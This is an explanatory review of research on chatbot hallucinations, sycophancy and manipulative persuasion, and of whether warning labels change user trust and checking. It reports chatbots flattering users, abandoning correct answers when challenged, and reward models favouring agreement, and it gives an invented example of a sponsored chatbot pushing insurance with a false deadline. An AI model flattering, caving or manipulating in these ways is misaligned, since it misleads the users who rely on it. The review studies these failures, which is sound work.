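# What users know about chatbot errors, flattery and manipulation, and whether telling them helps

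## What are the limits that users should know about, and what does it mean to be aware of them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow others. People ask them about money, health, law and work. *Ask ChatGPT*, a review for ordinary users (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025), cites a survey in which 60% of Americans had used chatbots for information and practical advice. Seventy per cent of users called ChatGPT helpful, and 10% said following its guidance had harmed them.

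Chatbot users should know about three limits. Chatbots state false things in the same fluent tone as true ones. They agree with the user more readily than they should. The company that runs a chatbot can also set it up to persuade or sell, with or without telling the user.

Being aware of these limits can mean knowing that chatbots make mistakes, suspecting that a particular answer is wrong, or acting on that suspicion. A warning can achieve the first without the other two, so it helps to know where each limit comes from and what a user would have to do about it.

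### How a chatbot produces an answer

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a chatbot, the model learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next word from the words before it. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the reply. No step in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true. Many chatbots can now run a web search and add the results to the text the model works from. This gives the model better material, but it still writes the reply one word at a time.

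The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into something that answers questions politely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning). It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Part of the score is usually based on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can then score far more replies than people could read.

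### Why this yields fluent falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a chatbot that is false or has no support in its sources. In an invented example, a user asks when their town's public library opened, and the chatbot replies, "It opened on 14 May 1911 with a collection of 2,300 volumes." Nothing in the reply marks it as a guess, but the library opened in 1926 and nobody recorded how many books it had.

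For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper, mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces such errors to both stages of development. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extended the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

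The first half of the argument concerns pretraining. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but it can't learn birthdays this way because they follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language version of the argument, uses pet photographs as an example. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

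In the formal version, any text generator can also be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The generator's error rate is at least roughly twice the error rate of that classification. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

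Post-training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. The second half of the argument explains why this has only partly happened. Most tests of language models work like an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses "September 10" when asked for an unknown birthday has one chance in 365 of scoring, and a model that admits it doesn't know has none. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

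| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A scoreboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the exam question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right answer earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and decline if the two answers conflicted. This simple safeguard reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer trying to raise the usual score would have a reason to leave it out.

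The claim about pretraining is a mathematical result under stated assumptions, while the claim about testing is a less certain argument about incentives. The paper found that most popular tests reward guessing, but it is harder to establish from outside how much those tests influence what companies build. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite researchers who hold that hallucinations are inevitable; OpenAI says they are not, because a model can always decline to answer. The useful point for users is that chatbots are more likely to be wrong about rare specifics, such as dates, minor biographical details and the titles of obscure works, than about common knowledge, and that a confident tone doesn't help users tell which answers are reliable.

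### Why training on approval yields agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when this is not warranted. Suppose a user pastes in a business plan for a café, with figures that show it losing money every month, and adds, "I think this is really strong." The chatbot replies, "It is! Your passion comes through on every page, and the concept is a winner."

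In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish sycophancy from hallucination. A sycophantic reply leans towards pleasing the user, but it can still be factually accurate. They also distinguish sycophancy from human flattery, because a flatterer wants something, whereas a chatbot's agreement results from how developers trained it.

Much of the evidence on what causes sycophancy points to human ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, then worked out which features predicted the reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.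 Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

A mild tilt can grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. In their idealised model of reinforcement learning, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β stands for how hard the training pushes. Say a model endorses a user's mistake in 20 replies out of 100, and the reward is just high enough to double the weight of an endorsing reply against a correcting one. After training, the share of endorsing replies is 40 / (40 + 80), or 33%. Push twice as hard and the factor becomes four, which brings the share to 50%. If the model never endorsed the mistake to begin with, there is nothing to amplify.

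Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. For questions that included a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the top-scoring reply from ever larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. So training on approval pushes towards flattery on a large minority of the questions where the user is mistaken. OpenAI saw a version of this in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for one ChatGPT update, among other changes. It began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

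Approval is only part of the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models at successive stages of training, and found two behaviours that started at different stages. Even models fresh from pretraining shifted towards a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. Backing down after an objection appeared later. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, but the finished versions dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Models already backed down in this way after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences,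 and in one family of models the preference training reduced it.

The percentages come from multiple-choice questions put to models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they may not hold for larger models or other kinds of questions. The order of events probably matters more, because it means that fixing the reward would remove only one source of agreement.

Experts disagree about which behaviors count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, about 94% of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. They broadly agreed that open flattery counts, but split over whether softened feedback, a reassuring tone and avoiding criticism do. Test results depend on the definition used, and Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model covered by one test and the least sycophantic covered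 by another. The definition also affects how well a warning works, because a user who hears that chatbots flatter people may watch for gushing praise and not notice when a chatbot leaves out an objection.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Developers mostly regard hallucination and sycophancy as faults, but some companies may want their chatbots to persuade. The company that runs a chatbot can give it standing instructions in a system prompt, which users normally don't see. OpenAI used one to reduce ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 while it prepared to fully withdraw the update responsible. A shop could use a system prompt to make its chatbot favour a brand.

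Persuasion here means any attempt to change what someone believes or chooses, whether open or hidden, fair or unfair. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the word in a similarly broad way, to cover rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim, misleading the person or exploiting a weakness, so that they cannot weigh it properly.

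Suppose a user asks which travel insurance would suit a week of hiking, and the chatbot replies, "I'd go with TrailSure. Most hikers choose it, and the price goes up tonight." The insurer pays the chatbot's operator for every sale, the price is not going up, and a cheaper policy offers the same cover. If the chatbot instead said that TrailSure was a paying partner and compared its price and cover with two rivals' policies, it would still be trying to sell and the user might still buy, but the user could judge the offer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws this distinction by tying rational persuasion to transparent goals and to evidence that holds up when the person examines it.

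Philosophers have had trouble reducing manipulation to one criterion. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that many researchers doubt whether manipulation has to be hidden. In its example of a guilt trip, an AI system shames someone into a charitable donation, and the target may see exactly what is happening and still donate. Defining manipulation as "bypassing rationality" also fails, because it covers some influence that isn't manipulative and leaves out some that is. Appeals to emotion aren't automatically unfair either, since emotions inform a good deal of sensible reasoning. The definition above therefore lists several routes, and the test for each is whether it leaves the person able to weigh the matter.

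Even fair persuasion can be harmful. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that someone can respect a person's autonomy, offer only reasons, and still lead that person into harm.

A disclosure is any notice to users about a system's nature, limits or aims. A warning label is a disclosure shown before or during a conversation, such as a banner above the chat. From a label disclosing that an insurer sponsors the chatbot, users can learn about the hidden aim, but not that the deadline is fake.

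### From knowing to deciding

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle chatbot errors, separates three things that studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is whether the answer affects the decision. Adding general knowledge of a limit before these makes a sequence of four steps, which can fail at any of them.

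Imagine a traveller who asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays. The chatbot says yes, and the museum is closed.

- **From general knowledge to suspicion.** The traveller knows that chatbots make mistakes, but this reply is short, clear and unremarkable, and no doubt arises. Blanchard and colleagues point to research showing that people in cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.
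- **From suspicion to verification.** The traveller has a doubt, but the museum's website is slow and the train leaves in ten minutes.
- **From attempting a check to finding the error.** The traveller checks a travel blog with out-of-date opening hours, which seems to confirm the answer. Verification took place and failed.
- **From the result to the decision.** The traveller finds the correct hours but has already told the children about the dinosaurs, and goes anyway, hoping for the best.

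Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" does not verify its answer. Claude 1.3, one of the older systems that Sharma and colleagues tested, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. Users can learn almost nothing from such an apology about whether the first answer was right.

The chain works somewhat differently for the other two limits. The praise for the café plan may contain no false sentence to look up. Suspicion here means asking whether the chatbot would have praised any plan, and verification might mean showing the figures to an accountant. For the insurance, suspicion means asking who gains from the recommendation, and verification means comparing other offers.

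Research covers reliance more than verification or skepticism. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify, all looked at reliance, six at verification and two at skepticism. When a warning fails in one of these studies, the reader often cannot tell whether people never became suspicious, became suspicious but did not check, or checked and missed the error, and each of these failures needs a different remedy.

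### Trust, reliance and the value of doubt

Trust is a user's attitude towards a chatbot, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is how the user acts on an answer, by adopting, changing or rejecting it. Trust doesn't always predict reliance, since a person who distrusts chatbots may copy an answer because a deadline is close, and a person who trusts them may still check a drug dose. In one experiment in the review, people found a chatbot-style search tool more satisfying to use even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Lower trust scores after a warning are therefore not enough to show that the warning improved anyone's choices.

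Relying less on a chatbot is not always better either, because users can reject right answers (underreliance) as well as accept wrong ones (overreliance). To compare how each affects accuracy, suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user who rejects an answer falls back on a guess that is right half the time.

| What the user does | Right answers kept | Right guesses | Total correct |
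|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Rejects 15 wrong and 5 right answers | 75 | 10 | 85 |

The user who rejects at random throws out 16 right answers along with 4 wrong ones, and ends up worse off than someone who accepts every answer. The last user rejects just as many answers but gains five right ones overall. A good warning therefore has to improve discrimination, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, and not only raise doubt. If the user's fallback is right half the time, rejecting answers helps only when more than half of the rejected answers are wrong.

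If the chatbot is right 95 times in 100 instead of 80, rejecting 20 answers at random and guessing instead lowers the total to 86. That is a loss of nine correct answers rather than six, so blanket suspicion does more harm as chatbots improve. If the chatbot is right 80 times in 100 but the user looks up the 20 rejected answers instead of guessing, and finds the right answer 95% of the time, the total rises to 83. Looking things up can therefore make up for being poor at telling which answers are wrong, but it takes the user time.

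Most experiments on warnings compare people who saw a warning with people who did not. They report an effect size (d or g), which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher-scoring group then scores above about 58% of the other group. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, so an interval from −0.1 to 0.5 is compatible with both no effect and a moderate one. Preregistered studies generally deserve more weight because the researchers publicly committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking comparison afterwards.

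## What do users already know about chatbot errors, and do they check?

Most people say they already know that chatbots make mistakes, and those who do will learn little from a warning. The most detailed evidence comes from *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and household income. The researchers work at Google and at the research institute of the Ad Council, a non-profit that produces public-service advertising. They asked about generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or video, and gave an advanced chatbot as their first example.

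### Most people expect mistakes

In the survey, 70% of respondents said these tools make mistakes sometimes, often or very often, while 18% said rarely and 2% said never. More respondents called the results trustworthy than untrustworthy, but only 11% called them very trustworthy.

The 70% figure comes from a direct question, which makes it easy to agree that mistakes happen. Kelley and colleagues cite another survey, by Li and colleagues, in which US adults judged fictional scenarios involving generative AI. Only 27% mentioned failures such as hallucinations. The two surveys differ too much for a strict comparison, but many people who accept that chatbots make mistakes may not think of those mistakes unprompted.

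Respondents also rated five kinds of mistake, and a majority thought each kind happens at least sometimes. Getting facts wrong and contradicting experts ranked highest, with 21% saying each happens often. Although language models rarely misspell words, 54% expected typos and grammatical errors at least sometimes. A user who expects errors to look sloppy may take clean prose as a sign that the facts are right.

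Kelley and colleagues also examined who expects frequent mistakes, using odds (the number of people who give an answer divided by the number who don't). People who called themselves very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it errs often or very often, compared with people unfamiliar with it. Those who were very or extremely concerned about it had 4.6 times the odds of those with no concern. For people who found it very or extremely useful, the odds were about a quarter as high. After adjusting for these attitudes, the researchers found no detectable difference between people who used generative AI and those who didn't.

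People who were very familiar with the tool also had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results. So familiar users were more likely both to trust the tool and to expect it to fail often. Those views are consistent, since a source can be worth using and still need checking, but the finding is a problem for any study that treats lower trust as proof of better understanding.

### Chatbot use has grown, and so has perceived error

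The Google and Ad Council survey is more than a year and a half old. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, though Pew worded that question differently. Of the users in 2026, 86% search for information with a chatbot and 42% get medical advice from one. Some 37% are extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, and 16% have little or no confidence. The question does not distinguish confidence in writing requests from confidence in spotting errors.

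Public awareness of chatbots has also grown. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the report on the same survey, 44% of adults had heard a lot about them, up from 28% in 2024. Among non-users, 45% gave distrust of the information as a major reason for not using chatbots, behind lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%). A warning inside the chat window therefore reaches only people who have decided that chatbots are good enough to use.

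Pew returned to the subject in August 2026, this time asking about news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever do, 57% at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate, up from about half in 2025.

These percentages reflect only errors that people noticed or thought they noticed, so a reader who missed every error would report none. The rise since 2025 could mean that chatbots got the news wrong more often, that readers got better at catching mistakes, or that readers became more suspicious in general.

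Pew also asked people who get news from chatbots how hard it is for them to determine what is true. The 2026 figures below come from Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarised the survey. The 2025 figures come directly from Pew Research Center.

| Telling what is true in chatbot news | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24% | 29% |
| Difficult | about 33% | 36% |
| Not sure | 42% | 34% |

Fewer people are unsure than a year ago, while more say they find it easy and more say they find it difficult. Seven in ten still don't find it easy. Pew did not test people's ability, so the 29% who say it is easy may include both skilled readers and people who have never caught a mistake.

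### Trust barely changes from topic to topic

The British survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) gives the best view of which topics people trust chatbots on. In December 2025, it asked 2,002 adults how much they trusted chatbots and five other sources. Each person rated the sources on two topics, picked at random from six.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
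|---|---|---|
| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

Apart from relationships, the topics differ by only eight percentage points on the broader measure. On every topic, people trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts and online search, but more than newspapers, television and social media. They also trusted chatbots less than friends and family on every topic except climate change.

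One person can easily trust chatbots "at least somewhat" on legal matters and still expect them to make mistakes, because "at least somewhat" is a low bar. The 69% for legal matters and the 70% of Americans who expect mistakes therefore don't show that the two publics disagree. The topics are also too broad to show whether people trust chatbots where they should. Someone who trusts chatbots "somewhat" on legal matters may or may not know to be warier of a rare detail, such as the filing deadline at a particular court.

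These figures probably overstate how much the UK public trusts chatbots. Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the UK population on age, gender and region, but they recruited through Prolific, a website where people volunteer for studies. In their sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% nationally in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic, so a sample with this many users will lean towards trust.

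### Many can say that chatbots err, but not why

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi three open questions about what hallucinations they had encountered, how they spotted them, and why they thought models hallucinate.

Many students correctly explained that a model predicts the next word from patterns and has no way to verify the result. Others believed that a model looks answers up. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned". Another blamed hallucination on errors in the code. Shoufan and Esmaeil don't say how many students held each belief, and a sample of 63 students at one university couldn't show how common each belief is among the public. But these students were about to graduate in computer engineering, so other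 people probably don't understand hallucination any better.

A model can get a fact wrong even when its training text contained it. The database picture matters because it misleads users on this point, implying that an answer is safe if the fact was somewhere in the training text and that enough text would end hallucination. The bug picture suggests waiting for the next update. Students who blamed gaps in the training data were closer to the truth. The database picture is also now partly true, because many chatbots can search the web.

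The same belief appeared among the American respondents, and some gave it as a reason for not checking. One told Kelley and colleagues, "I trust it because it has access to the entire internet".

The students' methods for spotting hallucinations were weaker than their theories about them. Just over half of their 96 usable comments about detection described judging the answer directly, for instance noticing that it was illogical or "doesn't make sense". This method fails when a wrong answer sounds convincing, which several of the same students had complained about. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that relying on it also skews which errors students report. Invented references were among the most common complaints, perhaps because anyone can look for a paper and find that it doesn't exist, while flawed reasoning in an unfamiliar subject is much harder to see. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite a study in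 which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with 55% accuracy, and 44% in complex cases.

The remaining comments described checking the answer in some way. In seven in ten of these, students used something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code. In the other three in ten, they went back to the same model. Asking the same question again has some value, because an answer that changes each time is probably a guess. Some students asked the model how confident it was, which is a poorer test.

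### Three quarters say they check

Kelley and colleagues asked their American respondents an open question about whether they check results, and if so why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% described checking at least some of the time. Only 13% said they always check, and 24% said they rarely or never do. One researcher sorted the answers into categories, with advice from a colleague.

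A quarter of those who answered said they compare the results with other sources, usually a search engine or a website. Some follow the links that the chatbot gives, and a few ask a second chatbot or a human expert. People check because they have seen mistakes before, the matter is important, or an error would embarrass them in front of a client. Those who don't check say that they only use AI for trivial things, that it is usually right, that checking would use up the time they had hoped to save, or, in one case, that they are lazy.

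Eleven per cent said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This saves a lot of work but relies entirely on the user's first impression. Kelley and colleagues point out that such users may not check an answer if all its errors are hard to detect.

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, and those who say they check "at least some of the time" can include people who rarely do. Suppose that 100 people each get 20 answers a week, and 75 of them check one answer each. All 75 can truthfully say that they sometimes check, yet 96% of the answers go unchecked. People report less checking when asked about a specific habit. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an article on the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, puts the share who regularly click through from AI-generated news to the original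 sources at 4%. Among active users, 44% trust such news.

### What people do in recorded conversations

Conversation logs avoid the problem of self-report. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026), Biswas and Lin analyzed 98,007 real conversations from two collections. ShareChat holds conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent, and the study used only those in English from the United States up to July 2025.

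The researchers paired each chatbot answer with the user's next message, which gave them 489,283 pairs. A language model sorted the user's messages. In the paper's example, a chatbot says that according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who replies "Where does it say that?" is checking, one who replies "The notice says Monday" is challenging, and one who simply carries on is accepting. The model set aside a quarter of the pairs, mostly because the answer contained nothing to check or the user's message didn't engage with it.

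In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users visibly questioned the answer 28.7% of the time (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). Biswas and Lin don't split this total into checking and challenging, but they do report that after users accepted an answer, their very next message asked for support or confirmation 8% of the time and disputed the next answer 10% of the time.

Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. This group included 14% of the conversations that opened with a technical problem and 5% of those that opened with a writing task. One likely reason is that users can easily see when a program fails to run but may not notice when a paragraph is weak.

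The wording of an answer barely predicted what the user did next. Biswas and Lin tried to predict the user's next move from features such as hedging, confident language, disclaimers and links. Their predictions scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored slightly higher, at 0.59. Users were a little more likely to check after an answer that expressed uncertainty.

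The answers often gave little help to users who did want to check them. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, and 1.3% included a web address. The true difference between these figures is probably smaller, because a human reviewer found that about a third of the detected appeals to authority were false alarms, and some platforms' records omit links that users may have seen on screen.

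It is tempting to set the 28.7% beside the 75% and conclude that people exaggerate. The numbers don't allow this, since one counts people and the other counts messages. The log figure could also be wrong in either direction as a measure of checking:

- It misses every check outside the chat. Someone who looks up the answer on a government website and then carries on counts as accepting. Someone who looks it up and never comes back doesn't count at all, because the study needs a next message.
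- It includes messages that verify nothing. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, and a user who disputes a correct answer counts as challenging.
- The conversations are not a random sample. People choose which ones to share, and a spectacular blunder may be more tempting to share than a competent recipe.

The model made some errors in sorting the messages. A single reviewer agreed with it on 89% of the messages it had labelled as checking, 92% of those labelled challenging and 81% of those labelled accepting. Nobody measured how many sceptical messages it missed. Still, the logs show that users let most checkable answers pass without visibly questioning them, and rarely ask for evidence.

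### Flattery and selling are nearly absent from the surveys

All of this evidence concerns factual errors. Representative surveys of what the public knows about chatbot sycophancy or manipulation are hard to find. Neither topic appears among the five kinds of mistake that Kelley and colleagues listed, or in the published questions from Pew's February survey. In the UK survey, 70% of respondents worried about the potential risks of chatbots, but the question didn't name any.

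Smaller studies suggest that some people have noticed the flattery. One of the engineering students listed a model that "agrees with everything you say" as a warning sign. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) describe Reddit users who test for sycophancy by comparing chatbots or checking whether answers stay consistent. Some people coping with trauma or isolation sought out the affirmation. People who discuss sycophancy on Reddit have already noticed it, so the study can't show how common such awareness is. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) was a laboratory study in which novices worked with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most participants failed to tell the two apart, but a dozen recalled over-agreeable chatbots from real life once an interviewer raised the subject.

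### People would rather hear what to do

There is some evidence on what people want a notice to say, at least about factual errors. Kelley and colleagues showed respondents sample texts about generative AI, some as long as a blog post paragraph and others short enough to sit beside an answer. Respondents used one digital highlighter to mark words they liked or found helpful, and another for words they disliked or found unhelpful.

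Reminders to double-check or verify the results did well, as did statements that the technology keeps improving and that users' feedback helps. General statements that AI makes mistakes or can be inaccurate did poorly, and text about inconsistent results did especially badly. The researchers recommend that companies avoid vague, repeated warnings, at least for regular users, and give clear advice on checking instead.

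The advice is plausible, but the exercise measured what people like to read, not whether any of the texts led them to check an answer or catch an error. People may dislike reading about inconsistency because it is unwelcome news, but it is one of the more useful things to know about, since conflicting answers to the same question are a sign of guessing. Kelley and colleagues also recommend telling users about rigorous testing and steady improvement. That would suit a company that sells chatbots, and it could raise trust without helping users spot false answers.

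Some respondents thought the popular messages were incomplete too, because "Verify the results" doesn't explain how. "I would like to know how they want us to double check," one wrote. Others asked how often AI is wrong and on which subjects it is more reliable, but none of the sample notices included this information.

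## What does a general warning that chatbots make mistakes do to trust and decisions?

Most people who use a chatbot see a general warning. The version of ChatGPT's notice that researchers have tested reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Toolnavs' *Claude's three most common prompts* gives Claude's similar notice as "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses."

Companies put these notices in different places. The *AI patterns library* from TechMagic, a design firm, shows Microsoft Copilot's notice under the text box, the most common position. Claude's is under the reply, near the copy button, where TechMagic expects people to notice it. On the travel site Booking, the notice starts at the top of the chat and scrolls out of view after one or two replies. According to Uxcel, which teaches interface design, such notices are often in small or pale type, and their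 wording stays the same whatever the conversation is about.

Users have to leave the chat to find a more detailed warning. In *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may sound confident when it is wrong and can invent quotations and studies, and recommends treating its answers as a first draft. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic tells users not to rely on Claude as their only source of truth and to examine high-stakes advice carefully.

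Microsoft's warning about Copilot went furthest. TechSpot reported that the October 2025 terms of use described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", while the company was promoting it heavily and building it into its office software. After criticism in April 2026, Microsoft called the wording "legacy language" and promised to change it, according to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026). Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing can suppress the doubt that a company's disclaimer should raise.

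### The notice made no detectable difference to decisions or beliefs

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the exact wording of ChatGPT's warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short case descriptions, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each case. A reply labelled as ChatGPT's then argued for the other diagnosis, and the student could switch. A randomly chosen group saw the warning displayed prominently with the reply.

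The switching rate was 15.9% with the warning and 15.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of switching with the warning runs from 0.46 to 2.59 times the odds without it, which corresponds to a switching rate of roughly 8% to 32%. The trial could therefore have missed a fairly large effect in either direction, and its title makes a stronger claim than the data support. The trial also can't show whether the students who switched were wrong to do so, since the cases had no single right answer.

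Kıyak and colleagues think the students trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), the students averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. The comparison is loose because these students could only keep or switch their answer, while someone estimating a price can move part of the way towards the advice. Medical students also don't always discount AI so heavily. Solan (2026) reported a randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in which misleading AI explanations lowered junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy and correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

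In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the same notice on the general public. Their first experiment divided 603 US adults into six groups of about 100. Most groups read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. One group saw ChatGPT's notice after the article. Everyone then did a word puzzle for a minute before rating their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

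The notice had no significant effect on agreement with the theory or on trust. For agreement, the data were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. For trust, they were only 1.6 times as likely, so the notice could still have reduced trust slightly.

Before reading the article, one group read a longer, 174-word explanation of how AI picks up human biases and can't tell true from false when it generates text. They trusted AI less afterwards, but the article swayed them about as much as it swayed people who had read no explanation.

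In a second experiment, with 620 people, the 301-word explanation described how AI tools invent statistics, quotations and experts. The article that followed contained such inventions, including research by a professor who doesn't exist. Trust fell again. Agreement with the theory also fell slightly (d = 0.25), but the drop in agreement wasn't statistically significant. Another group instead read a 77-word correction after the article, saying that some of its arguments were misleading and outlining criticisms of the theory. The correction had a statistically significant effect (d = 0.36), although the two approaches didn't differ significantly. Readers who got both ended up close to a control group that had never read the misleading article.

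So people can lower their opinion of AI in general and still keep a belief that an AI system has just given them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little economics to spot the flaws in the arguments. The experiments are a limited guide to chatbots because participants read an article rather than chatting with an AI, and because agreement with a contested economic theory is partly a matter of opinion.

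### A warning helped people who were already judging accuracy

In 2023, ChatGPT's interface carried the notice "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison (2023) called it clearly inadequate after a lawyer submitted ChatGPT's invented cases to a court, because ChatGPT makes errors and then invents new details to support them.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 212 people a series of questions and answers with nearly the same warning beside them, and showed 207 people the series without it. Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers written by GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as spotting a false answer. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle falsehood and six a blatant one. For a question with the correct answer "white", the subtle version said "pale violet hue", while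 the blatant one said "a brilliant shade of neon green" and claimed that the world's space agencies kept this secret.

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, subtly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating, blatantly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtly false answers spotted | 25% | 32% |
| Blatantly false answers spotted | 48% | 57% |

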